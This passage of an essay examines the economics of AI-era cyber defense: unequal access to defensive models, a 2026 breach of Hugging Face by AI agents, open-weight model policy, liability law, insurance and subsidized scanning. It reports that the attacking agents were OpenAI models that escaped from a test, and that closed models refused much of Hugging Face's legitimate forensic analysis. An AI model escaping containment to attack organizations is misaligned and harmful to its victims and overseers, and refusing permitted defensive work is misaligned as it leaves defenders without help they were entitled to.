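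Data from before agents carried out large campaigns are somewhat encouraging for defenders. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) describes work by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain, who found substantial improvements in several areas, including software flaws, but no similar improvement in the harm attacks caused.

The result may also differ between rich and poor organizations. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow notes that only about 50 organizations had access to Mythos for its first two months, and about 200 after Anthropic expanded the program. She expects small and foreign firms to suffer most, because they may be refused the best models or unable to afford the tokens and staff to use them.

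Small firms benefit when large ones fix shared software. Anyone who keeps Firefox up to date gets Mozilla's 271 fixes for free. But those fixes don't protect a shop's custom-built website or a clinic's router that no longer receives updates. AI defense could therefore make the average computer safer while leaving the most exposed organizations worse off.

### When a closed model refused

The safeguards on closed models can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. To find out what the intruders had done, its staff needed a model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which included real attack commands.

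Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally meant that the stolen passwords and keys in the logs never left the company's systems.

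Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that open-weight models could enable widespread and devastating cyberattacks. Forlini reports that Amodei and others have said governments may need to restrict these models. The best argument for restricting them is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or ban its users after release. Others argue that open models help defenders more than attackers, and the Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need them.

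The incident is much weaker evidence about the overall balance between attack and defense. The attackers were OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, that had escaped from a test. Keeping a model closed didn't prevent this attack, but the case doesn't show how many criminals use open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, and Hugging Face, which distributes open ones, both have a commercial interest in the dispute. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

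Closed models could serve defenders better if their makers checked who was using them. By May, Anthropic had announced a program that lifts some restrictions for verified security professionals. But a firm under attack may not have time to apply, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. A small firm without suitable hardware would have to rely on a security company to keep one ready.

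### Who should pay?

Much of the burden of insecure software falls on people who can do little about it. Volunteer maintainers have to deal with vulnerability reports, and shop owners have to install updates or risk a break-in.

Secure defaults move this work to large providers. A web host that updates PHP for all its customers does the testing once and protects even those who would never have installed the fix. Customers may still pay for the work through higher prices, but they no longer need the skill or time to do it themselves.

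However, a provider's mistake can affect all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike's did. A provider's protection can also be incomplete. During the PHP emergency, Cloudflare invited the public to try to get past its filters, and Deniz reports that someone did.

Liability would give software makers a financial reason to find flaws before release. In the earlier example, a maker liable for its users' $30 million of work could justify spending far more than $10,000 on testing. American law mostly puts the cost on the company that was attacked. Surnow notes that Equifax paid $575–700 million in settlements after its 2017 breach, while SolarWinds was not held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. She finds no clear precedent for suing software makers when the victim took reasonable care, and says it is also unsettled whether AI companies are liable for what their models do.

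The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which will require makers of most digital products to ship them with secure settings and provide free security updates. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. A separate EU directive extends no-fault product liability to software sold from December 9, 2026, but it compensates only individuals, so a firm robbed through flawed business software can't use it. Neither law applies to open-source software supplied outside a business. This spares volunteers but doesn't settle who should pay to repair their programs.

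Insurance spreads losses among many firms, and insurers can require precautions or charge less to firms that take them. For a small firm, the discount may be too small to matter. In Chubb's data, about 1.4% of small American firms made a claim in 2025, and Verizon put the median loss at $38,000, which implies an expected loss of about $530 a year per firm. If multi-factor authentication cut claims by 31%, as Marsh's data suggest, it would save the insurer about $164 a year per firm. The average loss is probably well above the median, so the saving could be several times larger. Insurance does nothing for the many small firms that don't buy it. Britain has tried to reach some of them by including free insurance with Cyber Essentials certification for organizations with a turnover below £20 million.

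Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan small firms' networks without giving the firms access to the most capable models. A government could pay for this at roughly the attackers' prices. At $4 per firm, testing a million consenting firms would cost $4 million. If agents got into 8% of them, as in the Cairn campaign, 80,000 firms would have something to fix. A day of repairs at each firm, at $60 an hour, would cost about $38 million in total, more than nine times as much as the testing. A program that paid only for the scans would leave small firms with most of the cost.
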